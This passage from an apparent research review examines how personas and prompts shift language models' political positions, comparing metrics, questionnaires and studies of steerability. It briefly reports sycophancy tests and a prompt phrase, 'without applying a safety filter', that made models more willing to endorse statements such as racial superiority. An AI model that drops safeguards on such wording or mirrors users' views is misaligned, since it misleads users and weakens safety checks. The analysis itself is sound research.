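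In their last experiment, the researchers mixed both versions of the questions, which cancels any general tendency to say yes. They gave nine answered examples to six larger or newer models in six languages. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano moved on both axes in every language. Most of the others, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, moved little and mainly on personal freedom. Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English, although it had covered 46.4% of the PCT chart in the biography experiment.

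The final result weakens the case for answered examples. The large economic shifts came from tests in which a yes answer always counted toward the same side, and they mostly disappeared when yes counted toward the left on some questions and the right on others. The set of models also changed, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the last experiment found good evidence that examples moved a political position on both axes only in the GPT-5 models.

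Sample answers also have to match what the people they represent would say. For example, a set of left-wing answers could include "no" to the question "Should religious institutions be allowed to refuse to perform same-sex weddings?" Many supporters of same-sex marriage would answer "yes" because they also support religious freedom. Taking the answers from a survey of the group would avoid this kind of error.

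### Short labels and long descriptions

Debevc and colleagues compared short labels with several-sentence descriptions of a persona's economic and social principles. They wrote five wordings of each for the four quadrants of the PCT and for a centrist. In the larger models, the long descriptions usually pushed the economic score further towards the extremes. In models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, length made no difference.

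Only three of the eight models had fewer than about 8 billion parameters: Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Gemma 3 1B did not respond to the content of the statements under any persona, and the other two followed most personas weakly, so there was little persona effect for a longer text to strengthen. The threshold therefore describes these two model families and is not a general rule about how large a model must be to use detail.

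The cause of the effect in the larger models is also uncertain. Debevc and colleagues suggest that these models are better at combining a long description with each statement. But a long description also contains more political content, some of it close to the PCT's statements. Padding a label with irrelevant text to the length of the long description would show whether length alone matters.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of stating a persona's race and gender. Debevc and colleagues cite it as evidence that detailed descriptions work better than labels, but it didn't vary length or ideology. The nine ways combined three methods of assigning the role with three methods of indicating the group. The role came from a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a request to think of such a person, or an interview in which the respondent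 had already given these details. The group appeared as an ordinary description, as a labelled category ("a person of gender female"), or only through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

Across five models, both the interview format and surnames reduced stereotyped wording when the personas described themselves. Some models also described Hispanic personas in a language other than English, even though every prompt was in English, and the interview format and surnames largely stopped this.

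The effect on survey answers was smaller. In OLMo 2 7B, the model that came closest to real American respondents, the average distance between the model's answers and the real group's fell from 0.14 to 0.12 with the interview format, but only when the interview stated race and gender explicitly. Random answers would score 0.25. With surnames the distance stayed at 0.14, so a phrasing that reduces stereotypes does not necessarily make the opinions more accurate.

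### Controls for a set of personas

When researchers compare a left-wing persona with a right-wing one, the two texts should be as similar as possible apart from their politics. The invented personas below each have 21 words and share a sentence structure.

| Direction | Persona |
|---|---|
| Economic left | "You believe the state should own the railways and tax companies more, and you think markets often leave poorer people behind." |
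| Economic right | "You believe private firms should own the railways and pay lower taxes, and you think regulations often leave poorer people behind." |
| Neutral | "You believe every family should own a dog and walk it daily, and you think cats often leave busy people alone." |

Equal length matters because a longer text may have more influence whatever it says. Bućan and colleagues kept their 12 personas between 70 and 250 words, so one could be more than three times as long as another. They also tested a neutral text of matching length, which confirmed that length did not explain their results.

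The texts should also match in tone and style, and each should describe its position as a supporter would. The hardline authoritarian persona in the same study begins "Order sanctified, control as salvation" and describes human nature as "dangerous, sinful, and weak". Few people who want a stronger state would introduce themselves this way. A model given a caricature may answer as one, and if only one side of the comparison is a caricature, the model will seem easier to steer in that direction.

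Writing a persona at several levels of intensity shows whether a stronger version produces a larger shift. Bućan and colleagues wrote three levels for each direction, using hedged language at the moderate level and absolute language at the most extreme, so tone changed along with political content. A cleaner scale would keep the tone constant and change only the policy, for example from higher taxes on large companies to public ownership of utilities and then to the abolition of private firms.

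Each position also needs several phrasings. Debevc and colleagues used ten per persona, counting both lengths, so they could estimate how much the wording mattered. Bućan and colleagues ran a single text ten times for each combination of direction and intensity, so they could not tell whether another description of the same ideology would have affected the models differently.

The neutral persona is necessary because even a non-political biography can shift a model's score. Suppose a model scores -3 on the economic axis without a persona, -2 with a neutral one and +1 with a right-wing one. The right-wing persona shifted the score by 4 points, but 1 of those points may come from having any persona at all.

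A centrist persona is no substitute for a neutral one, since it contains a political instruction. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 61% of the economic statements, but as a centrist it did so for only 21%. Even an ordinary occupation, such as historian or business owner, could introduce a political lean. Averaging over several neutral personas with unrelated details makes it less likely that one of them will distort the comparison.

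## Measuring how far a persona moves the model

Researchers can judge a persona by how far it moves a model or by how close it brings the model to the intended position. Displacement is the distance between the model's baseline position and its position under the persona. Proximity is the distance between the position under the persona and the target, so a smaller figure means a closer match. The two measures can rank the same personas in opposite orders, which has caused some confusion about whether models are easier to steer to the right.

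### Displacement, proximity and dispersion

Suppose a model starts at an economic score of E₀ and a social score of S₀, moves to (E₁, S₁) under a persona, and has a target at (Eₜ, Sₜ). Then

displacement = √((E₁ - E₀)² + (S₁ - S₀)²)

proximity = √((Eₜ - E₁)² + (Sₜ - S₁)²)

If a persona is only about economics, researchers can measure proximity on the economic axis alone.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a baseline score of 70 on the economic axis of 8values, which runs from 0 (right) to 100 (left). Its other scores never change.

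| Persona | Target | New score | Displacement | Proximity | Share of the available distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 100 | 90 | 20 | 10 | 20/30 = 67% |
| Far right | 0 | 25 | 45 | 25 | 45/70 = 64% |

The right-wing persona moves the model more than twice as far as the left-wing one but leaves it further from its target, because the model started 70 points from the right-wing target and 30 from the left-wing one. The last column divides the movement by the model's starting distance from the target. By that measure, the two personas work about equally well.

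Bućan and colleagues summarise each model by its mean dispersion, which is its average displacement over a set of n personas:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n

This average does not show differences between directions. The invented model has 30 points available on one side and 70 on the other, so its average is 50, the same as for a model that starts in the centre. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* uses "dispersion" differently, to mean the average distance of the personas from their own mean position, so its figures are not comparable.

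### Seven commercial models in May 2026

Between 19 and 21 May 2026, Bućan and colleagues gave the 70-question 8values test to seven commercial models, using the system prompt to assign one of 12 personas. The personas covered four directions (economic left, economic right, libertarian and authoritarian) at three levels of intensity. Each model took the test ten times with each persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers in total. The table shows mean dispersion on the economic and society axes, which both run from 0 to 100.

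| Model | Mean dispersion |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24.0 |

To estimate the uncertainty in these averages, the researchers repeatedly drew 12 personas at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and recalculated each model's dispersion. The 95% intervals are wide, and those of neighbouring models overlap substantially, so the exact order of the models is unreliable.

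Bućan and colleagues instead divide the models into a top three, with an average of 32.67, and a bottom four, with an average of 27.11. They report a p-value of 0.029 for this split but present it only as a description, because they chose the groups after seeing the ranking. The p-value is not evidence of a real difference, because there are 35 ways to pick three models out of seven, and putting the three highest in one group always gives 1/35, or 0.029. A better sign of a real difference is that Kimi and Qwen moved the most on all four axes of the questionnaire.

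A single average can also mislead about a particular model. Gemini moved 22.1 points on average on the economic axis but only 12.3 on the society axis.

The researchers tested whether a long system prompt moves a model regardless of its content by giving DeepSeek a 228-word persona with no ideological content, the "Reflective Inquirer". It moved the model 3.94 points, compared with an average of 37.78 for the four most extreme political personas. Length therefore explains little of the effect in DeepSeek, but a neutral text might move the other six models more. Some of the 3.94 points may also be chance, because random variation between two sets of runs would almost always produce a distance above zero, even if the persona had no effect.

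Two smaller checks also used DeepSeek. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.1 reduced the model's displacement under the extreme authoritarian persona only slightly, from 45.8 to 41.2. When the prompt explicitly allowed refusals, the model refused 5 of 420 questions, so forced choice was probably not hiding widespread reluctance to answer.

### What the persona's share of the variation means

Bućan and colleagues' main result is a comparison of variance shares (η²). The persona's share is the variation between the personas' average scores divided by the total variation in scores. The interaction in the table is the variation that arises because the same persona affects models differently.

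| Axis | Persona | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 88.2% | 2.5% | 8.4% |
| Society | 93.1% | 0.7% | 5.1% |

The persona's share was even higher on the government axis, at 95.6%, and it was 91.8% on the diplomatic axis.

These figures are high partly because the researchers wrote the personas to cover the ideological range, as they acknowledge. Suppose personas move every model 40 points to one side of the centre or the other, while the models sit 5 points to either side of their average. The variances are 40² = 1,600 and 5² = 25, so personas account for 1,600/1,625, or 98%, of the total variance. If milder personas moved the models only 10 points, their share would fall to 100/125, or 80%, even though the models would differ from each other as much as before.

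Personas can account for a high share of the variation in scores without moving the models far. They moved the models much less on the diplomatic axis than on the other three, but accounted for 92% of the variation there because little else changed the score.

The best evidence that all seven models followed the personas is the small interaction between model and persona, which accounts for only 5 to 8% of the variation. Bućan and colleagues emphasize the model's small share, arguing that a model with rigid guardrails would have made it larger. But a rigid model would mostly increase the interaction. Suppose one model moves 40 points left or right as instructed and another stays at zero under both personas. Both average zero, so the model's share is zero, and the interaction accounts for half of the variation.

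Sakhawat and colleagues found that the choice of model accounts for at least 95% of the variation on both PCT axes. This is compatible with Bućan and colleagues' result, though the two appear to conflict, because a variance share depends on how widely the researchers varied each factor. Sakhawat and colleagues varied only a few words of the instruction, while Bućan and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and changed the persona.

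*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a third design, in which 11 models wrote roughly 74,000 passages on 14 topics in 16 languages. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in what counted as a neutral position as the choice of model did.

Bućan and colleagues also say that a model's default position captures less than 3% of the variation that matters in interactive use. That would hold only if people used a mix of personas similar to the study's, in which a third were at the most extreme level. Someone who asks about rent control without a persona gets the model's default position.

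### When a stronger persona stops moving the model

Saturation is the point past which a more extreme persona produces no further movement. Bućan and colleagues found signs of it in the economic-left personas. The most extreme version, a revolutionary who regards all wealth as theft, moved Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok less overall than the middle version did. Kimi and Qwen also scored less far left on the economic axis under the revolutionary persona, but their total displacement still grew because their society scores kept moving.

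The models chose "neutral" only 1.9% of the time as the revolutionary, compared with 37.9% without a persona, so they were not avoiding a position. Training may limit how extreme their answers can become, or the questionnaire may not be able to register views beyond a certain point. The models' average economic score as the revolutionary was already about 92 out of 100, and a revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies might disagree with a statement in favor of taxing them more, which would lower the score.

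The wording of the personas could also be responsible, since each level had only one text. The researchers treat the saturation counts as a description of these runs and do not claim that they show any particular model reversing.

### Labels that moved some models the wrong way

Bernardelle and colleagues tested shorter instructions on the seven open models from their biography experiment. They compared each model's PCT position under each biography with and without the label "right leaning authoritarian" or "left leaning libertarian". The shifts are therefore relative to the biography alone, not to the model's baseline. In the table, positive numbers are shifts to the right or towards authoritarianism.

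| Model | "Right leaning authoritarian": economic, social | "Left leaning libertarian": economic, social |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | +1.42, +2.66 | +0.68, -1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52, +3.71 | -0.74, -0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59, +1.36 | +2.83, -0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | +1.82, +1.83 | +1.12, -1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67, +7.18 | -1.02, -1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20, +6.87 | -0.90, -1.89 |
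| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55, +6.88 | -1.77, -2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. The left-libertarian label moved every model towards libertarianism, but it also moved three of the four small models to the right economically. In Qwen 2.5 7B, that rightward shift was larger than the one the right-authoritarian label produced. All the differences are statistically significant, but with 200,000 biographies even tiny differences would be, so their size and direction matter more. The small GPT-5.1 pilot showed the same general pattern as the large models.

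The label may explain some of the failures. A small model could respond more to the free-market associations of "libertarian" than to "left leaning". "Left leaning" is also mild, so if a model playing a biography's character already gives answers well to the left, following the label faithfully could move it towards the centre.

The result also varies between experiments. In the 2024 experiment, which used the same questionnaire and persona collection, Mistral and Zephyr moved about 2 points to the left under the label "left libertarian". Testing several labels that avoid the word "libertarian", such as "left-wing opponent of state power", would show whether the small models are hard to move toward left-wing economics or misinterpret "left libertarian".

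### Does the starting point explain the asymmetry?

Bućan and colleagues also found that personas moved models further to the right than to the left. Their extreme right-wing persona moved the models 51.97 points on average, compared with 37.76 for the left-wing one. The authoritarian persona moved them 49.30 points and the libertarian one 25.50. The researchers attribute the difference to the models' starting positions. Most started on the left, so they had further to move to the right, as in the invented example.

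This explanation works well on the economic axis. The models ended 7.85 points from the target with the left-wing persona and 11.48 points from it with the right-wing one. Movement on one axis cannot exceed the total displacement, so the average economic baseline must have been between about 54 and 63. From any starting point in that range, each persona moved the models between 78% and 83% of the available distance, so the models followed the two personas about equally well.

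The government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100, is a harder test for the explanation. The average baseline was about 56. The authoritarian persona lowered the score by 49.9 points and the libertarian one raised it by 29.3:

authoritarian: 49.9/56 = 89% of the available distance

libertarian: 29.3/(100 - 56) = 67% of the available distance

With the authoritarian persona, the models started further from the target but ended closer to it, about 6 points away compared with about 15. The starting point therefore cannot explain the gap between 89% and 67%. Bućan and colleagues describe the asymmetry as a difference in how far the models moved, not in whether they complied, since every persona moved them in the intended direction.

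The authoritarian text may have produced the larger shift because its wording is caricatured, and a less absolute libertarian text would move any model less. The statements on the government axis might also be easier to answer as a committed authoritarian. Debevc and colleagues found that a persona combining authoritarian and left-wing views did not move most of their models towards authority, so the gap does not show that models generally shift more readily in that direction.

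The starting point also can't explain the shifts away from the target in the small models that Bernardelle and colleagues tested. Starting close to the target limits how far a model can move towards it, but doesn't make the model move away unless it has already passed the target.

A similar asymmetry appears when the prompt describes the user instead of the model. Törnberg and Schimmel found that introducing the user as a conservative Republican shifted six models' answers eight times as far as introducing the user as a progressive Democrat. They measured the shift by how closely the models' answers matched those of each party's supporters.

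Much of that difference disappears when each shift is divided by the largest shift possible in that direction. The models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77% of questions without a cue, 85 to 93% with the progressive cue and 14 to 43% with the conservative one. Using the middle of each range, the progressive cue moved the models about 58% of the way to 100%, and the conservative cue moved them about 61% of the way to zero.

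Törnberg and Schimmel looked for a ceiling effect. Models that started further left moved further right under the conservative cue (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left under the progressive one (-0.79). This fits the geometric explanation, but it is weak evidence because there were only six models and each shift is measured from the baseline. If chance makes a model's baseline look too left-wing, its move to the right will also look too large, which produces a correlation even when there is no real relationship.

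Question wording creates the same difficulty. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), phrasing a question in favour of one side shifted nine models' answers by 0.74 points on average, while phrasing it against that side shifted them by 0.23. The paper notes that its design cannot separate the effect of the models' starting positions from other causes of the difference.

### Steerability indices

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that takes the baseline into account. They put one or more statements of principle in the system prompt and then ask the model whether it would say other statements on the same subject. The answers give a profile, which is an estimate of how likely the model is to show a trait such as political liberalism, with the uncertainty of that estimate. The steerability index towards the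 trait is

γ⁺ = (W(p, p⁺) - W(pₖ, p⁺)) / W(p⁺, p⁻)

Here p is the baseline profile and pₖ is the profile after k statements. The profiles p⁺ and p⁻ belong to a model that always shows the trait and one that never does, respectively. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one profile into another. If each profile puts all its probability on a single point, W is the distance between the two points.

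The index is the improvement in proximity to the target divided by the length of the scale. An index of 0.5 means that the prompt moved the model closer to the target by half the scale, and a negative index means that the model moved away from the target. A second index measures movement away from the trait in the same way.

Because the index divides by the whole scale, a model that starts close to the target can never score highly. In the invented example, the left-wing persona scores (30 - 10)/100 = 0.20 and the right-wing one (70 - 25)/100 = 0.45, although both covered about two thirds of the distance available to them. Miehling and colleagues call this available distance the steering capacity, W(p, p⁺). Dividing by it instead distinguishes a model that had little room to move from one that resisted the prompt.

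Their political results show how much the baseline matters. With one statement in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had an average index of 0.16 towards the political traits and 0.51 away from them. Without steering, it scored 0.92 on the liberal trait and 0.60 on the conservative one, an average of 0.76. If the political index averages those two traits, the model could move at most about 0.24 towards them and 0.76 away from them. On that assumption, it covered about 67% of the available distance in each direction, and the apparent threefold asymmetry came entirely from the baseline. Llama 3 8B had similar indices, 0.17 towards the traits and 0.50 away from them, but it covered more of the available distance towards the traits (about 80%) than away from them (64%).

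Adding more statements usually moved the models further, and the more capable models levelled off sooner. Miehling and colleagues suggest that these models infer the intended persona from a few statements, so the rest add little. In some cases, especially with Phi-3 medium, extra statements reduced the effect. One possible reason is that safety training teaches models to resist long lists of examples, which people can use to make a model break its rules. All six models in the benchmark are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the benchmark's method is more useful today than its scores.

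### Why some system prompts have little effect

These large movements seem hard to reconcile with Bianchi and colleagues' finding that political system prompts barely affected most of their models. Bućan and colleagues used larger models and longer prompts, which probably explains part of the contrast. It cannot explain all of it, because Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to a political label in Bianchi and colleagues' study, while adding three words moved the same model 4.52 points to the right in Bernardelle and colleagues' study. Bernardelle and colleagues put the label in the user's prompt, directly after the statement. Bianchi and colleagues put it in the system prompt and followed it with four non-political questions and randomly chosen answers, which may have weakened its influence.

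The scoring differed as well. A count of yes answers changes only when the model switches sides, whereas a PCT score also changes when "disagree" becomes "strongly disagree". A model could therefore consistently adjust how strongly it answers to fit a persona and still appear not to move on a yes/no test. Running the same labels in both positions and scoring the answers both ways would show which difference matters most.

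### Pluralism, instruction-following or sycophancy

Some researchers want models to be able to represent many value systems instead of imposing one on everybody, an aim known as steerable pluralism. This requires high dispersion, since a model that cannot leave its default position is of little use to people who hold other views. But high dispersion is not sufficient, because a model can move a long way without resembling real supporters of the persona's ideology.

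The simplest explanation for Bućan and colleagues' results is that the models followed instructions, since the system prompts told them what to believe. Jan Batzner and colleagues similarly interpret their test with German party leaders as showing steerability rather than sycophancy. Neither a system-prompt persona nor a party leader's role reveals the user's views, so a sycophantic model would have no view to agree with.

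Saturation is weak evidence against pure sycophancy. Bućan and colleagues offer it as further evidence because a model that mirrors the prompt should move further with each stronger persona. But even a perfect mimic stops moving when it reaches the end of the scale, and it may score less far left if the questionnaire treats a revolutionary's objections to reform as right-wing answers. The researchers say only that saturation is compatible with some internal limit.

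Törnberg and Schimmel came closer to testing sycophancy by describing the user. Their cue was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", which a model could also read as an instruction to answer like a conservative. They accept that instruction-following probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the only cause. If it were, they reason, ideologically committed models should resist the cue, yet the models furthest to the left moved the most. But models that follow instructions well should end up near the same target wherever they start, so instruction-following alone would also move the models furthest to the left the most.

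Researchers could separate the two influences more clearly by giving the model a socialist persona in the system prompt and having the user describe themselves as a conservative. A model that follows instructions would keep answering as a socialist, while a sycophantic one would move towards the user's views.

Low dispersion is also hard to interpret, because it may come from consistent principles, reluctance to take sides or filtering of particular topics, which Bućan and colleagues suggest as a possible factor in DeepSeek's low score. The meaning of a shift also depends on how the model answers without a persona. Qwen chose "neutral" for 81.6% of those answers and Gemini for only 6.4%. Much of the change a persona causes in Qwen may therefore come from moving away from "neutral", while Gemini mostly has to change positions it had already taken.

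### Who sets the persona

Steerability lets users choose an assistant with compatible values, but it also lets a company choose the assistant's politics for them, through a system prompt they often can't see. OpenAI's rules rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so the user may not be able to override that choice.

A product can create a persona without anyone writing it, by building a profile from a user's earlier conversations and automatically adjusting it to improve the replies. Bućan and colleagues point out that no identifiable person has then chosen the political position, and the user may have no way to inspect it. Bernardelle and colleagues call the possible result "silent ideological drift", in which the slant of the answers changes with what the system infers about the user. They demonstrated the underlying shifts on a questionnaire but did not look for drift in products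 or measure effects on users. Their proposed remedies include testing models with many different user profiles and telling users when personalisation may have changed how an answer presents an issue.

The question of who should set a model's political default is most pressing when the user is a child. Parents, schools, companies and regulators may all have a claim to decide how a tutoring system discusses politics, and they may disagree. Bućan and colleagues argue that they should at least know the range of positions the tutor can take before deciding who sets its default.

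## Judging how closely the persona matches the target ideology

A persona may shift a model's answers a long way and still produce opinions that no supporter of the ideology would share. Researchers have judged the match against three kinds of target: a corner of the political compass, a party's published positions and the answers of real people.

| Target | What a close match shows | What it leaves open |
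|---|---|---|
| Corner of the compass | The answers point the way the questionnaire's makers expect | Whether anyone holds that set of views |
| Party platform | The model can reproduce positions on concrete issues | Whether it would answer like the party's voters |
| Survey respondents | The model reproduces a group's averages, variety or combinations of opinions | Whether it would match other groups, countries or years |

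A corner is the easiest target to use because it needs no outside data. But a respondent reaches it only by giving the most extreme answer to every relevant statement, which hardly any real socialist or libertarian would do. A persona that moves a model closer to the corner could therefore make it less like the people who hold the ideology.

### Counting answers that point the right way

Directional agreement is the share of answers that point towards the target ideology. Debevc and colleagues take the model's most probable answer to each Political Compass Test (PCT) statement and check which way it moves the PCT score. "Agree" and "strongly agree" count the same, so the measure doesn't reward extreme answers. Random answers have a directional agreement of 0.50.

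On the social axis, agreement points the same way on 31 of the 43 statements, so a model that gave the same answer to everything could score 31/43, or 0.72. The researchers therefore calculate the share separately for each of the two groups of statements and average the two results, which gives such a model (1 + 0)/2 = 0.50.

Gemma 3 1B scored 0.50 throughout. The averages for the other seven Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models are:

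| Persona | Economic answers | Social answers |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The authoritarian-left persona has the highest economic score and by far the lowest social one. Three quarters of its economic answers are left-leaning, but its social answers are split almost evenly between authoritarian and libertarian. Weighting the statements by how much they count toward the PCT score barely changes either figure.

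Without a persona, about 63% of the seven models' social answers were already libertarian. The libertarian-right persona's score of 0.63 therefore doesn't show that the models followed the "libertarian" half of the instruction, since they would have scored about the same by ignoring it.

Compared with the baseline, the authoritarian-left persona did move the models towards authority, although Debevc and colleagues describe it as failing to move most of them in that direction. If 63% of the social answers were libertarian without a persona, 37% were authoritarian, and the persona raised that share to 48%. The share rose in all seven models, most of all in Gemma 3 27B, from 30% to 53%. But the persona left the models near the midpoint, while the authoritarian-right persona took them to 67% authoritarian answers.

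The models also took strong positions rather than moderate ones. As an authoritarian leftist, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for 87% of the social statements, but some of its answers were authoritarian and others libertarian.

### Whether the model or the questionnaire is at fault

Refusals do not explain the result, because the models nearly always gave an answer. When they wrote out their answers in English, only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left explanations on social statements contained a refusal phrase, though a strict phrase search will miss some subtler evasions.

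Some of the written answers suggest another explanation. When playing the authoritarian left, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It also rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation and addressing the social causes of crime. Gemma 3 12B similarly cited poverty and inequality when it argued against putting punishment before rehabilitation. The PCT scores all three answers as libertarian. Debevc and colleagues selected these answers as examples, so they do not show how common this reasoning was.

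These answers are hard to call mistakes, because someone can want a socialist one-party state and also oppose racism and blame crime on poverty. The PCT's social axis combines views on state power, punishment, race, sex and religion into one score, so a respondent who is authoritarian about the state must also be a traditionalist to score near the top. But The Political Compass uses Stalin as its example of this quadrant, and his government punished offenders harshly, so a persona modelled on the historical regimes should probably have accepted harsh punishment. The answers seem to reflect the version of the authoritarian left that is closest to the models' default views.

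Evidence from 8values, which separates the government axis from the society axis, also points to the questionnaire. Bućan and colleagues gave seven commercial models an authoritarian-left persona called "The Vanguard Collectivist". Four landed in the intended quadrant of the economic and government axes, but all seven stayed on the progressive side of the society axis, above 60 out of 100. A respondent who is both statist and culturally progressive would score near the middle of the PCT's social axis, much as Debevc and colleagues' models did. The two studies used different models and prompts, so this is only suggestive.

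A more direct test would divide the PCT's 43 social statements into those about state power and those about morals, race and punishment, and calculate directional agreement for each group. If the models accept a one-party state but reject the statements in the second group, the questionnaire is the main problem. Giving the same statements to people who hold left-authoritarian views would show which answers to expect.

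A model can also move closer to the authoritarian half of the chart for the wrong reason. One prompt version told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out their answers, this wording moved the social score towards authority in all 12 model variants, by 0.6 to 3.1 points. It did not make them better at following personas in general. Directional agreement clearly improved in 18 of the 48 combinations of model variant and persona, and clearly worsened in 15. The models had become more willing to agree with particular statements, including the one about racial superiority, whichever persona they were given.

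### The centrist persona

Centrism doesn't correspond to a corner of the chart, so the obvious target for a centrist persona is the middle. A model can reach the middle by giving milder answers without changing sides on any statement, and Gemma 3 27B mostly did this. As a centrist, it chose one of the two "strongly" options for 26% of the social statements, down from 57%, and the drop on economic statements was even larger. The share of its social answers that pointed towards liberty barely changed, from 70% to 71%, and the share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

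The model still took the left-libertarian side about as often as before but expressed it more mildly, which appears on the chart as a move to the centre. The chart cannot show whether real centrists answer this way. They might give mild answers throughout, or hold firm left-wing views on some issues and firm right-wing views on others.

### Asking for two positions at once

Each of the 12 personas in Bućan and colleagues' main study specified a direction on only one axis. In two smaller experiments, they tested whether the same seven models could take a position on two axes at once. One experiment combined economics with government, and the other economics with society. Each used four personas of similar length, one for each combination of directions, and each model took the 8values test five times with every persona.

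The researchers joined a model's four average positions into a quadrilateral and measured how much of the chart it covered, whereas Bernardelle and colleagues measured coverage by counting grid cells. They also compared the model's distance from the corners with familiar combinations of positions to its distance from the mixed corners. The familiar corners are the libertarian left and authoritarian right on the government chart, and the progressive left and traditional right on the society chart. A positive gap in the table means that the model ended up further from the mixed corners.

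| Model | Coverage, government chart | Gap, government chart | Coverage, society chart | Gap, society chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 38.7% | 3.9 | 32.5% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33.9% | -0.7 | 32.9% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 33.6% | 2.7 | 23.2% | 12.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 30.9% | 11.4 | 25.7% | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.3% | 10.7 | 11.3% | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 5.7 | 10.6% | 8.0 |
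| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.8% | 4.2 | 12.7% | 5.8 |

A square covering 38.7% of the chart would have sides of about 62 points, and one covering 10.6% would have sides of about 33. So even the most flexible model was well short of the corners, and the least flexible ones stayed in a fairly small region around the middle. These figures are lower limits, since four prompts with one wording each cannot produce every position a model could reach.

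Claude's place in the second group is surprising. Its average displacement in the main study was 29.2 points, close to GPT-5's 31.4, but it covered less than half as much of either chart when it had to combine two positions. A model's response to simple personas may be a poor predictor of its response to compound ones.

In 13 of the 14 comparisons, the models got closer to the familiar corners than to the mixed ones. The exception was Grok on the government chart, where it got about equally close to both. On the society chart, Grok had the second-largest gap between the two of any model.

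Part of this pattern may come from the questionnaire, because an 8values statement can count on several axes at once. If agreeing with a statement adds points for both equality and progress, a model playing a left-wing traditionalist has to give up points on one axis to gain them on the other, however well it plays the role. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the models' own tendencies. They have published the weight of every statement, so someone could calculate the answers that come closest to each corner and compare the models with those instead of with the corner itself. That would show how much of the gap is unavoidable under this scoring.

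### Changes that the persona did not ask for

The four personas on the government chart specified positions on the economy and state power, but not on the society axis. Society scores still varied across the four personas by 32 to 62 points, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 83 points on the economic axis. Every model moved to the traditional side with the authoritarian-right persona, scoring between 20 and 39, and stayed on the progressive side with the other three.

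Chang and colleagues studied unrequested changes more generally in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025). According to Bućan and colleagues' summary, recent models are less steerable than they appear because requested changes in behaviour bring unrequested ones ("side effects").

An unrequested change can still be accurate. Someone who wants both free markets and a strong state may well be more traditional than average, and a model asked about religion has to infer an answer. When the goal is to simulate a population, the inference is wrong only if it is stronger than the real connection between the two opinions. A user who wants an assistant to argue for lower taxes has more reason to object, because they didn't ask for its views on religion to change. Researchers can see such changes only if they measure them, and an audit limited to a political questionnaire will also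 miss changes in qualities such as tone or accuracy.

### Party platforms

A party's published positions are a more concrete target than a corner of the political compass. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) tested how six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere role-played German party leaders, using the 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from one federal and ten state elections between 2021 and 2023. Each persona gave the leader's name, party, gender, year of birth and education.

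Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) tested ChatGPT-3.5 with personas in May 2024 and reported detailed results in a preprint. The table shows the percentage agreement when the prompt told the model "You are [politician]."

| Leader's party | Agreement with that party, no persona | Agreement with that party, persona | Party with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU (conservative) | 54.7% | 67.8% | CDU/CSU |
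| Greens | 63.5% | 70.0% | Greens |
| FDP (economic liberal) | 53.3% | 61.0% | FDP |
| SPD (social democratic) | 61.6% | 66.7% | Greens, 68.2% |
| Left | 58.8% | 65.4% | Greens, 67.1% |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 55.9% | CDU/CSU, 63.8% |

Each of the six personas moved the model towards its target party, but only three made that party the best match. When given the persona of Alice Weidel of the AfD, ChatGPT-3.5 answered like a generic right-wing politician, agreeing more with the conservatives and the economic liberals than with the AfD.

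The agreement scores are also low in absolute terms. A perfect copy of the platform would score 100%, and random answers score at least 50% on average. The conservative persona raised agreement by 13 of a possible 45 points, or 29%. The personas for the other parties achieved between 13% and 22% of their possible gains. Reporting only that every persona moved in the right direction would have made the model look much better at this task than it was.

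A weak match could come from poor role-play or from poor knowledge of the party's positions. Batzner and colleagues tested this knowledge separately and found that the models had only a limited ability to state the parties' positions, especially those of centrist parties. Comparing the two tests statement by statement would help separate these causes. If a model states the SPD's position correctly but gives a different answer as the SPD's leader, the problem is the role-play.

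The researchers also ran a version in which the user claimed to be the politician. ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the AfD was almost the same when the user claimed to be Weidel (54.6%) as when the model was told to be her (55.9%). Batzner and colleagues call this personalisation rather than sycophancy because a benchmark cannot measure an intention to flatter. But a model that agreed with whatever the user believes would produce the same result, so the term does little to settle whether the model is sycophantic.

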